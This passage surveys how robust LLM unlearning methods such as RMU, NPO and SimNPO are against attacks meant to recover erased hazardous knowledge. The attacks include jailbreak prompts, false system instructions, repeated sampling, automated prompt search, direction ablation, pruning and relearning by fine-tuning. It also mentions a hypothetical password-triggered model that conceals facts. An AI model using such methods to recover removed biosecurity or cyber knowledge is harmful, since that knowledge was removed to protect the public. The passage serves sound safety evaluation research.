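Prompt attacks are the main threat to a hosted model and need few resources to run, so many comparisons of unlearning methods use only these attacks. Nearly all of these comparisons find that testing with plain questions makes an unlearned model look safer than it is, but they disagree about which method is most robust.

### Handwritten prompts

Early tests focused on a single model. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to forget Harry Potter, using text that replaced distinctive terms with generic ones. The unlearned model scored 77% lower than the original on Familiarity, a measure in which GPT-4 judges how well a model continues passages about Harry Potter.

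In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the unlearned Harry Potter knowledge. Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian didn't help. Jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) raised Familiarity modestly, as did putting the opening lines or a summary of a book in the prompt. The results changed most when they asked short-answer trivia questions, on which the unlearned model did slightly better than the original. They suspect that Familiarity made the unlearning look more effective than it was, because a model scores highly only if it uses Harry Potter terms, which the training had taught it to avoid.

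With only one unlearned model, there was nothing to rank. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (To and Le, 2025) later compared the same method with another, attacking both with prompt suffixes found using gradients. Which method was more robust depended on the size of the Llama-2 model.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, compared RMU with LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty that keeps the model's outputs on the retain set close to the original model's. They varied the prompts in several ways, such as putting five solved examples before each question (few-shot prompting), translating it, turning it into a poem or removing its technical terms. The table gives accuracy in percent on plain questions and with whichever prompt worked best.

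| Model | Questions | LLMU, plain | LLMU, best prompt | RMU, plain | RMU, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | General biology | 7.4 | 25.9 | 9.7 | 29.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | 18.5 | 25.4 | 14.6 | 29.3 |
| Zephyr-7B | WMDP cybersecurity | 14.3 | 14.3 | 10.6 | 24.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | General biology | 11.7 | 39.6 | 13.6 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | WMDP biology | 3.0 | 37.4 | 10.8 | 21.3 |
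| Llama-3-8B | WMDP cybersecurity | 1.0 | 17.8 | 6.0 | 16.4 |

Few-shot prompts worked best in five of the twelve cases and translations in another five. The solved examples in the few-shot prompts came from subjects such as jurisprudence and elementary mathematics, so they cannot have supplied the missing knowledge.

LLMU is more robust than RMU on all three question sets with Zephyr, and less robust on all three with Llama. In five of the six rows, the method that did better on plain questions did worse under attack. Some of these margins are very small, and Doshi and Stickland warn that results varied considerably between checkpoints trained with the same settings.

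Many of the scores are below the 25% that guessing would give, because a reply that chose none of the options counted as wrong. On the WMDP biology questions, the Llama model unlearned with LLMU answered only about 5% of the plain questions but about 77% of those in Hindi. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59% to 49%. The translation therefore mainly made the model answer more often. The model unlearned with RMU stayed near 30% accuracy on the questions it answered, with or without the best prompt, which suggests that it had lost more of the knowledge.

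A single prompt can also decide where a method ranks. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight methods on the same rephrasings of the WMDP biology questions. Zephyr-7B averaged about 30% accuracy across the rephrasings after unlearning with either RMU or ELM. Putting irrelevant Hindi text before the question raised ELM's accuracy to 57.3%, not far below the original model's 66.5%. No other method showed a comparable rise. ELM therefore does about as well as RMU on average but much worse in the worst case. Without the Hindi text, the tests would not have shown this difference.

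Models treated with TAR, GradDiff, RMU with latent adversarial training, or representation noising (a defence against harmful fine-tuning) also resisted the prompts, but they had lost general ability. Jang and colleagues caution that this loss may explain some of the models' robustness.

### Conversations

Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested whether telling a model it is wrong, as ordinary users often do, is enough to bring back unlearned knowledge. They asked the model a WMDP biology question, and if it answered wrongly, they told it so and asked again. In a stricter version, they also barred the model from repeating its first answer. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, in percent.

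| Method | Plain question | After being told "wrong" | Changed its wrong answer | Accuracy of a forced second answer | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 83.0 | 99.8 | 48.9 | 57.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 59.2 | 58.1 | 67.5 | 24.8 |
| NPO | 24.9 | 69.7 | 98.6 | 60.3 | 27.7 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 31.9 | 17.6 | 36.8 | 55.2 |

The feedback rules out one of the four options, so a model that guessed at random and always switched after a wrong answer would get 25% right at first and a third of the remaining 75% on the second try, or 50% in total. Gradient ascent and NPO score well above that. RMU scores far lower, but mostly because the model rarely changed its answer, and Pan and Wang suspect this reflects rigidity rather than erased knowledge.

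When forced to give a different second answer, the RMU model scored 36.8%, little better than the 33% expected from guessing among the three remaining options. Rigidity therefore can't be the whole explanation. However, after a conversation that included hazardous biology questions, the model's MMLU score dropped from 55% to 23%. Part of its robustness seems to be that it stops working properly once the forbidden subject comes up.

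The gradient-ascent and NPO models score close to chance on MMLU, so nobody would release them. These scores suggested that the models had lost almost all their knowledge, which makes it more surprising that they gave most of the right biology answers when prompted to try again.

RMU also came first in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026), which scored five methods by the highest accuracy that any of several jailbreaks achieved. On WMDP biology, RMU had the lowest score on both Llama-3-8B (28.1%) and Zephyr-7B (36.4%). These results do not come from black-box prompts alone, because two of the jailbreaks use a second model to steer a conversation and one uses gradients.

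The other four methods ranked in almost the opposite order on the two models. On Llama, from most to least robust, the order was ELM, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad, which keeps its forgetting updates at right angles to the retain set's gradients. On Zephyr it was SimNPO, OrthoGrad, NPO and ELM. Across all five methods, the rank correlation between the two models is only 0.1.

SimNPO ranked second on Zephyr, but the model was less accurate under the "worst-case" jailbreak (41.4%) than on plain questions (45.6%). A worst-case score should include the plain question as one of the attacks, although SimNPO would still be second. RMU succeeded on Llama, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on harmless questions close to the forgotten subject from 100% to 26%.

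### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always produces its most probable next token. Deployed chatbots usually sample, so the same question can get a different answer each time. An attacker can simply ask again. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure the result as the expected score of the most revealing answer among $k$ attempts:

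$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k}S_j\Big]$$

$S_j$ is the score of the $j$-th answer, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a full one. Drawing exactly $k$ answers and taking the highest score gives a correct estimate on average, but a noisy one. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore draw $n=200$ answers to each question and average over every possible choice of $k$ among them. If each answer either leaks or doesn't, and $c$ of the 200 leak, the estimate for that question is

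$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible batches of $k$ answers that contain no leak. If 2 of the 200 answers leak, the estimated chance of at least one leak is 1% for a single attempt and 87% for 128 attempts. A model can therefore pass a test with one answer per question and still offer little protection against a user who asks the same question many times.

On TOFU, models unlearned with NPO leaked 21% of the answers in one attempt and 75% in 128 attempts. With GradDiff, the rate rose from 26% to 84%. But it also rose from 17% to 62% for the reference model, which was never trained on those answers. Some TOFU questions, such as those about an author's gender or genre, have few plausible answers, so a model can get them right by guessing enough times. Much of the apparent leakage over many attempts is therefore probably luck, and scores from repeated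 attempts are hard to interpret without such a reference.

Repeated sampling barely changes the order of the methods. Of the seven unlearning methods in the TOFU comparison, only two change places between one attempt and 128. LoUK rises from 5% to 60%, while BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO, rises from 11% to 55%. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.96. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that the order stays the same in almost all their experiments, including when they change how random the sampling is.

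RULE, the paper's own method, ranks first with 4% leakage at 128 attempts. RULE samples answers during unlearning and adds the leaking ones to the forget set, so it trains against the same attack used to test it. It also leaks far less than the never-trained reference, and a gap like this can reveal what the model was meant to forget.

### Searching for prompts automatically

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of earlier attempts to choose and rewrite its prompts, which repeated sampling does not do. An attacking model writes many variants of a forget-set question, and the unlearned model answers them. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the hidden answer it reveals. For multiple-choice questions, the score is instead the probability that the unlearned model gives to the correct option. The search keeps the best prompts, and the attacker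 rewrites them, making large changes to those that scored poorly and small changes to those that nearly worked. The search stops when an answer leaks or when it reaches its limit of five rounds and 4,220 prompts.

The search needs only black-box access to the unlearned model, but the attacking model is also given the hidden answer, which a real attacker usually wouldn't have. The prompt may also give the answer away. Diamant and colleagues dropped a similar automated attack, PAIR, because its prompts often contained clues.

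The table shows the percentage of questions that leaked, out of 400 from TOFU and 100 from WMDP biology. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate its own earlier outputs with the forgotten words made less likely. AltPO penalises the original answer and rewards a plausible alternative.

| Method | TOFU, plain | TOFU, 1,000 samples | TOFU, REBEL | WMDP, plain | WMDP, 1,000 samples | WMDP, REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
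| GradDiff | 0.0 | 1.75 | 8.25 | 21 | 24 | 31 |
| RMU | 0.25 | 1.75 | 16.5 | – | – | – |
| IDK with DPO | 0.0 | 4.75 | 22.0 | 28 | 58 | 69 |
| IDK | 0.5 | 3.25 | 22.0 | 32 | 66 | 93 |
| AltPO | 1.5 | 13.25 | 30.0 | – | – | – |
| NPO | 4.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 | 25 | 44 | 60 |
| SimNPO | 2.0 | 45.25 | 60.0 | 22 | 26 | 33 |
| UNDIAL | – | – | – | 26 | 51 | 85 |

For every method, REBEL finds more leaks than a thousand samples do, often several times as many. But the two attacks rank the methods in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on TOFU and 0.94 on WMDP. An evaluator who only wanted to rank these methods could have skipped REBEL's search and used sampling alone.

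The rankings differ far more between benchmarks. Five methods were tested on both TOFU and WMDP, and the rank correlation between their REBEL scores is about 0.05. GradDiff is the most robust on both, but the order of the other four reverses. SimNPO is the weakest on TOFU and second on WMDP, while plain IDK ties for second on TOFU and comes last on WMDP. Rybak and colleagues cite the swap between NPO and SimNPO as evidence that standard metrics don't predict what prompts can recover. The two tests also differ in model size (one billion parameters for TOFU, eight billion for WMDP) and in how they score an answer, so any of these differences could explain the change in ranking.

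The WMDP scores need particular caution because the search rewards any wording that makes the correct letter more likely. With thousands of attempts, it may push even a model that lacks the knowledge towards that letter. The results include no such model, so it is unclear how much of IDK's 93% is recovered knowledge. Scores also vary with the search settings. In a smaller TOFU test with SimNPO, three schedules for the same search found leaks on 42%, 47.5% and 51% of the questions.

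### Four methods under eight kinds of prompt

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) adapted REBEL's loop to compare NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU under eight kinds of prompt. Each method was applied to the same Llama-3.2-3B model to make it forget two of TOFU's fictitious authors, who are the subject of 40 questions. A separate model wrote the prompts and reworded those that failed. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with methods ordered from most to least robust.

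| Kind of prompt | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 75.0 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 87.5 | NPO, AltPO, SimNPO, RMU |
| Appeal to authority | 82.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 87.5 | NPO = SimNPO, RMU, AltPO |
| False system instruction | 87.5 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 | SimNPO, NPO = RMU, AltPO |
| Direct question | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 | NPO, SimNPO = AltPO, RMU |
| Hypothetical | 80.0 | 77.5 | 85.0 | 82.5 | SimNPO, NPO, RMU, AltPO |
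| Multiple choice | 47.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 70.0 | AltPO, NPO, SimNPO, RMU |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 60.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 82.5 | NPO = AltPO, SimNPO, RMU |
| Completing a text | 72.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 95.0 | NPO, AltPO, SimNPO, RMU |
| Average | 72.8 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 84.3 | NPO, SimNPO, AltPO, RMU |

The attacks succeed 87.5% of the time on the model before unlearning, so none of the methods gives much protection. NPO has the lowest average attack success rate and RMU the highest, but RMU is worst under only five of the eight kinds of prompt, and AltPO is worst under the other three. When the methods are compared by their highest success rate under any kind of prompt, SimNPO ranks best with 85%, ahead of NPO with 87.5%.

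On plain questions the order was different again. SimNPO had the best forgetting score (0.999), followed by NPO and AltPO (0.919 each) and RMU (0.765). These scores are p-values from TOFU's comparison of each unlearned model with a reference model that was never trained on the data to be forgotten. All four are far above 0.05, so their order is weak evidence about which method forgot most.

Most of the orders in the table are also weak evidence. With 40 questions, a single answer changes a success rate by 2.5 points, so SimNPO's lead over NPO by worst case rests on one answer. If the true rate is 80%, the standard error is

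$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{40}}\approx 0.063$$

or about 6 points. For the difference between two methods it is about 9 points if their errors are independent. Two methods would then have to differ by some 17 or 18 points under one kind of prompt, or seven questions, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Among NPO, SimNPO and AltPO, the largest gap under any kind of prompt is 7.5 points. Their order could easily change with another 40 questions.

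All methods answered the same questions but showed little tendency to leak on the same ones. Gupta and colleagues matched the answers by question and kind of prompt, and the correlations between the methods' leakage scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.29, the highest being between SimNPO and RMU. With correlations this low, using the same questions for every method removes little of the noise from the comparison. The choice of questions could also favour one method by accident, since the questions on which NPO leaks are generally not those on which AltPO leaks.

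RMU's higher average has better support. Its success rate is higher than SimNPO's under all eight kinds of prompt, and higher than NPO's under seven, with one tie. However, the 320 answers from each method are not independent, because the eight kinds of prompt reuse the same 40 questions about the same two authors. If they were independent, the standard error of the 11.5-point gap between RMU and NPO would be about 3.2 points, and the gap would be more than three standard errors. If answers to the same question correlate at 0.3, for example, the standard error is about 5.7 points, and the gap is only about two standard errors.

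Nearly three quarters of that gap comes from multiple choice, step-by-step reasoning and text completion. Over the other five kinds of prompt, the averages range from 80.5% for NPO to 85.5% for RMU, with AltPO at 84.5%. If the suite had included only those five, the four methods would have looked about equally weak.

The judge adds another source of error. Over all 1,280 responses, its scores have a correlation of 0.92 with the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. But overlap can be high even when the key fact is wrong. Gupta and colleagues had a team member check ten selected responses without seeing the judge's scores, and this person agreed with the judge on seven. Two of the three disagreements were false alarms by the judge. In one, the model invented occupations for an author's parents and the judge gave the response 0.739. In the third disagreement, the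 model revealed the correct answer, but the judge's score of 0.190 was just below the threshold.

The check included three responses from RMU, with scores of 0.189, 0.213 and 0.214. The human reader found no leak in the first two and a partial leak in the third. A threshold slightly above 0.2 would have counted all three as failed attacks. The three AltPO responses scored between 0.41 and 0.95, and the reader found a clear leak in each. The check raises the possibility that RMU came last because many of its answers scored just above the threshold, but ten hand-picked responses can't establish a ranking.

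Gupta's team also asked the 40 questions in seven other languages, without any adversarial wording. Only 2.95% of the responses passed their threshold for a leak, and no method stood out. Differences in scoring may explain why translation succeeded in the tests by Doshi and Stickland. Those tests used multiple-choice questions, for which the model only has to name a letter. Gupta's team measured word overlap, which would miss a correct answer in Hindi if the reference answer is in English.

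The four methods also appear in REBEL's TOFU test, where the order from most to least robust was RMU, AltPO, NPO and SimNPO. The rank correlation with the averages from Gupta and colleagues is −0.8, although both teams used TOFU and the same kind of search. With only four methods, that could well be chance, but the tests also differed. REBEL's used a smaller model that had to forget 20 authors instead of two, and its judge treated scores of about 0.8 as no leak, while Gupta's team counted anything above 0.2 as a successful attack. The judges were different models, so their scales may not match. Re-scoring the 1,280 responses with a higher threshold would show how much RMU's last place in the Gupta test depends on the threshold.

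## Comparisons that change activations or weights

When a prompt attack fails, either the model has lost the knowledge or the attacker has not found the right words. Tampering attacks help to tell these apart because they don't depend on wording. But an attack that changes enough of a model can teach it the answers, in which case the attack's success doesn't show that unlearning failed. The more careful studies therefore limit the attack so that it cannot supply the missing knowledge. Their results differ from those of the prompt comparisons. For example, RMU often did well against prompts but is unusually easy to undo in some of these tests.

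### How tampering brings knowledge back

The simplest attack adds a vector to the activations at some layer while the model answers. RMU, for example, moves the activations for hazardous text towards a fixed point, so an attacker might add a vector that moves them back. This leaves the weights unchanged, so if the right answers return, the weights must still have held the knowledge, and unlearning had only kept the later layers from getting activations they could use.

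That conclusion holds only if the attacker has limited freedom to choose the vector. A single vector used for every question cannot contain the answers to a thousand questions. But if the attacker optimises a separate vector for each question to produce the right answer, the attack might push even a never-trained reference towards the correct letter.

The same caution applies to attacks on embeddings, the vectors that represent the words of a prompt before the first layer processes them. An attacker who changes these vectors freely can give the model inputs that no text could produce. A successful attack suggests that the knowledge was in the weights, but not that anyone could retrieve it with a text prompt. Shankar and colleagues list these attacks among those against which current benchmarks cannot certify that knowledge has been removed.

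An attacker can also remove a direction from the activations. To find it, the attacker runs the original and the unlearned model on the same hazardous text, averages each model's activations at a given layer, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the direction $r$. The attacker then deletes that component from every activation $h$ at that layer:

$$h' = h-(h\cdot r)\,r$$

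If removing one direction at each layer restores the knowledge, unlearning had worked mainly by adding a signal along that direction, and the rest of the computation was still intact. A failure to restore it is weaker evidence, because unlearning may have spread its changes over many directions, or the attacker may have removed the wrong one. A forum post, *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, describes a test on a Llama model unlearned with RMU and an invariance penalty. Removing the direction behind the model's refusals cut its refusal rate from 98% to 0%, but accuracy on WMDP biology did not recover, and the 95% confidence interval excluded any gain above 1.4 points. In that model, refusal and unlearning evidently worked through different mechanisms.

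Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the training text determines how to interpret a successful attack. If the text contains the answers, any model could learn them, so only the speed of recovery is informative. The evaluator must compare that speed with how fast a reference model never trained on the subject learns the same text. If the text is unrelated to the subject, it cannot supply the answers, so any that the model recovers must still have been in the weights. Text on a neighbouring subject is an intermediate case, because it can make some answers easier to guess.

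Shankar and colleagues distinguish three depths of unlearning: suppressed behaviour, weakened internal representations, and true forgetting, which means matching a model never trained on the data to be forgotten. None of the method families they reviewed achieves true forgetting.

### White-box attacks adapted to unlearning

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested whether unlearning protects better than refusal training against an attacker who has the weights. They used the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B and trained an NPO version themselves. The table shows percent accuracy on the 1,273 WMDP biology questions. The original model scored 64.4%.

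| Attack | What it changes | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| Logit lens | Nothing (reads activations) | 31.8 | 38.6 |
| Removing a direction at each layer | Activations | 64.7 | 45.1 |
| Pruning | Weights | 54.0 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | Weights | 62.4 | 47.4 |
| Enhanced GCG | Prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 |

The logit lens converts the activations at an intermediate layer into a prediction, as if they came from the last layer. It recovered correct answers from layer 19 onwards in the original model, but almost none at any layer of the RMU model, because RMU scrambles the activations early in the network. This scrambling is easy to reverse, since removing one direction per layer brought the RMU model back to the original model's accuracy, while the NPO model reached only 45.1%.

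RMU is therefore the more robust of the two methods when the attacker only reads activations, but the less robust under all four attacks that change activations or weights. An evaluator who relied on reading activations would have ranked the two methods in the wrong order for any attacker who has the weights.

Łucki and colleagues pruned (deleted) weights that mattered for hazardous text but not for general questions. This should destroy hazardous knowledge in an ordinary model, but it brings the answers back in an unlearned model because the weights that matter most for hazardous text include those that suppress the answers. The pruned weights made up 0.9% of the RMU model and 2.0% of the NPO model.

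Enhanced GCG is a prompt attack, but it settles the earlier doubt about why standard GCG failed against RMU. Łucki and colleagues adapted the attack to RMU by putting the optimised string before the question, to keep the model from detecting a hazardous subject, and by giving more weight to the early tokens. A string optimised on only six questions raised RMU's accuracy on the whole test from 29.9% to 53.9%, which shows that the knowledge was still in the model.

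Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set, which covers general biology and excludes the hazardous material, raised RMU to 61.6% and NPO to 52.7%, with a loss of less than 2 points on MMLU. With 1,000 examples, both models fully recovered, so NPO's advantage over RMU held only against fine-tuning on few examples.

Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in NPO, but some of its robustness may come from general damage to the model. The NPO model scored 52.1% on MMLU, compared with 57.1% for RMU and 58.1% for the original model, and its score fell to 45.6% when they removed directions from it. They also fine-tuned the NPO model on multiple-choice questions and the RMU model on ordinary text, so the two methods were not tested with quite the same attack.

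Łucki and colleagues also used DPO to train another copy of Zephyr to refuse questions about the same subjects. It scored 50.7% after direction removal, 50.4% after pruning, 57.3% after fine-tuning on five examples and 49.0% under enhanced GCG. Each score lies between those of the two unlearned models. The refusing model was clearly weaker than the unlearned models only under the logit lens, where the paper gives its score as 48.2% in the results table but 56% in the text. Against an attacker who could change the model, RMU gave less protection than the refusal training it was supposed to improve on.

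### Relearning from loosely related text

An attacker may have none of the hazardous material to train on. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether text that is merely related to the forgotten knowledge can bring it back. They used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, forget ten TOFU authors. They chose one book by each author as the target, then fine-tuned the model on questions that never mention that book. In a similar test, they made Llama-2-7B forget Harry Potter and fine-tuned it on passages without the words "Hermione" or "Granger".

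The attack recovered the missing title or name more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but less often after heavier unlearning. Running the attack longer did not always help, and on TOFU the success rate fell after about 40 steps.

Hu and colleagues suspect that unlearning leaves associations in place. Most forget losses lower the probability of each token given the tokens before it, which may not break the link between two names that usually occur together. They tested this on a model trained to memorise lists of first names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony". After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". When the original training data had contained the pair seven times, 17 steps of fine-tuning brought it back for all 100 test prompts. With three repetitions it came back for 23 prompts, and with one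 repetition for none. A fact that appears often and in many contexts in the training data should therefore be harder to unlearn robustly than a rare one.

The choice of text also mattered. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, and lists of women's names restored it 20% of the time. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" and gibberish each restored it 9% of the time.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes this kind of recovery mainly to shared syntax, with a shared topic playing only a limited role. If the forget set repeats a few rigid sentence patterns, later training on similar patterns can undo the unlearning even when the subject is different. The Japanese result fits this explanation, since the name was the same but the surrounding language was different. The paper also found that breaking up these patterns in the forget set made forgetting faster and consistently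 reduced relearning. If this is right, a method's robustness depends partly on how the forget set is worded, which most comparisons treat as fixed.

Hu and colleagues also attacked models unlearned on WMDP. They picked 15 questions, found public articles related to them, and had GPT write paragraphs of general knowledge that contained no direct answers. After fine-tuning on these paragraphs, the models answered 70 questions without answer options, and a judge model scored the replies from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B scored 5.92. The attack raised the score of the model unlearned with gradient ascent from 1.67 to 5.20, with GradDiff from 1.09 to 5.20, and with NPO from 1.00 to 5.08.

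Before the attack, NPO and GradDiff looked better than gradient ascent. Afterwards, the three scores were within 0.12 points of one another, far too close to rank. All three models were unlearned using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Hu and colleagues found that this makes relearning easier. But full-weight unlearning was not robust either, as the score of a model unlearned this way with gradient ascent rose from 1.27 to 6.2 after the attack.

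Hu and colleagues could easily get a model unlearned with RMU to answer multiple-choice questions correctly again, but could not get it to complete sentences. The same attack would therefore make RMU look fragile on a multiple-choice test and robust on an open-ended one. The attack also worked much better if the attacker knew which layer RMU had changed.

### Facts that the attack cannot teach

Related text can make an answer easier to work out even without stating it, so some recovery from such text could be new learning. To exclude this, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that uses sets of independent facts, where knowing some facts doesn't help anyone guess the others. One set consists of twentieth-century events and their years. Learning that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980, for example, doesn't help anyone work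 out that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975.

The evaluator randomly splits the facts into a training part $T$ and a held-out part $V$, and applies the unlearning method to both. The attacker then fine-tunes the unlearned model on $T$ only, and the evaluator measures its accuracy on $V$. Fine-tuning on $T$ can teach the model the facts in $T$ but not those in $V$. It can also undo a general tendency to withhold answers, which would affect $V$ too because the model unlearned both parts together. If accuracy on $V$ rises well above chance, the answers were still in the weights.

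The test rests on a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

$I$ stands for mutual information, which is zero when knowing the unlearned weights doesn't help in guessing the true answer. Nobody can compute it for a language model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on $V$ as an estimate. High accuracy shows that information remains, while accuracy near chance only suggests that it is gone.

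They tested GradDiff, RMU, and training on random incorrect answers, mainly on Llama-3-8B. Besides the historical events, they used MMLU questions from unrelated subjects and a version of WMDP from which they removed overlapping questions, leaving 785 of 3,260. The fourth dataset paired invented names with random birth years, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. For each attack, they trained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157. They tuned each unlearning method so that the model lost at most 5% of its original accuracy on the retain set.

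Deeb and Roger define the recovery rate as the attacked model's accuracy on $V$ divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For knowledge from pre-training, the rate was at least 88% for all three methods. For the birthdays, it was still high for RMU but below 35% for GradDiff and for training on incorrect answers.

A recovery rate of 88% overstates how much of the knowledge survived, because guessing contributes to the accuracy of both the original and the attacked model. If the original model scores 65% on four-choice questions, for example, the attacked model scores about 57%. That is 32 points above chance, compared with 40 for the original, so about 80% of the above-chance accuracy has returned. A model with no knowledge would have a recovery rate of about 38% here. Even with this correction, all three methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed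 it.

RMU is clearly the worst of the three methods on the birthdays, but all three fail on knowledge from pre-training, so their order there hardly matters. Pre-training knowledge is what developers usually need to remove. A test bed that adds facts by fine-tuning, as TOFU does, could therefore make the other two methods look robust when they are not.

The first version of Deeb and Roger's birthday set contained duplicate names with different birth years, and the attack seemed to recover the facts after every method. A reviewer's question led them to the error. When they made every name unique, most of the recovery after GradDiff and after training on incorrect answers disappeared. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post about the work, Roger concluded that invented facts are probably an unreliable way to study unlearning, though he noted that the conclusion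 rests on one dataset. Hu and colleagues did recover invented TOFU facts after gradient ascent, but mostly when the unlearning had been light.

Two checks support the test. The first showed that the attack does not teach the held-out facts. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model that had never seen the birthdays, its accuracy on the held-out ones reached at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The second showed that the attack can find hidden knowledge. They taught a model the birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then applied GradDiff using only the second half, so they knew the facts were still present. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack brought it back to 83%.

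A failed attack does not show that the facts are gone, because a method might hide each fact in a different way, and fine-tuning on some facts might then not uncover the others. The test also requires facts that people can separate, so it does not work for a skill such as programming. The discussion of Roger's post raises another problem. A developer could in theory make a model that resists fine-tuning and recalls hazardous facts only when the prompt contains a password, and the test would wrongly suggest that the facts were gone. However, Deeb and Roger broke representation noising, a defence built to resist fine-tuning, after a wider search over attack settings.

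The ranking also depended on the format of the forget set. RMU did better than GradDiff when the forget text was related to the test facts without necessarily containing them. GradDiff did best when the forget set, the attack and the test all used multiple-choice questions and the loss covered only the answers. Deeb and Roger suggest that RMU's forgetting extends further beyond the exact training text. This would help a developer who has only research papers to unlearn from, as in WMDP, but would matter less to one who has an exact list of facts.

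### Making relearning harder

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers an explanation for why relearning works so quickly. The activations for a body of text vary much more in some directions than in others. Principal component analysis finds these directions and sorts them by variance. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. In tests of several methods, unlearning mainly changed the dominant components, and relearning undid those changes first, often by more than 90%.

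A simplified model of training gives the share of the change along component $k$ that an attacker has undone after $T_r$ steps:

$$R_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component and $c$ is a positive constant. If a dominant component has 100 times the variance of a minor one, an attacker who has undone 99% of the change in the dominant component has undone only about 4.5% of the change in the minor one. By this formula, an attacker with 100 times as many steps would undo the minor change as well. The paper argues that this would fail in practice because the training signals from different examples largely cancel out along minor components.

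The proposed remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so training can lower the loss only by changing the minor components. The paper combines MCU with two existing techniques. MLP Breaking trains the network's MLP blocks, where much factual knowledge seems to be stored, to produce outputs orthogonal to the original ones. Collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR) filters dominant components out of the weight updates.

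The evaluation uses Deeb and Roger's design on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives percent accuracy on the held-out questions before and after relearning for seven of the sixteen versions tested. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity, 64.0% on biology and 68.4% on historical years.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 → 57.0 | 29.0 → 69.0 | 46.1 → 64.0 |
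| NPO | 23.9 → 57.1 | 25.9 → 66.7 | 27.9 → 63.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 26.6 → 36.9 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

Scores before the relearning attack poorly predict scores after it. On cybersecurity, the rank correlation between the two is −0.21. Of the seven methods, NPO had the second-lowest accuracy before relearning and the highest afterwards.

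The robustness rankings after relearning agree fairly well across the three subjects, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.86. Most of the agreement comes from the gap between the versions with CIR and those without it. Without CIR, RMU is the most robust of the four methods on cybersecurity and biology and the least robust on years. However, unlearning biology with RMU also lowered the model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%.

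After gradient ascent and relearning, the model scored 69.0% on biology, 5 points more than the original model. The extra accuracy cannot be recovered knowledge and probably comes from practice with the question format. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by giving the original model the same fine-tuning before comparing the two.

The paper presents the combination with MCU as the most robust. This holds on biology and years, but on cybersecurity the version with SAM did better, at 28.5% against 31.6% for the version with MCU. Uneven forgetting doesn't explain the difference, because the two started from nearly the same accuracy and had similar MMLU scores.

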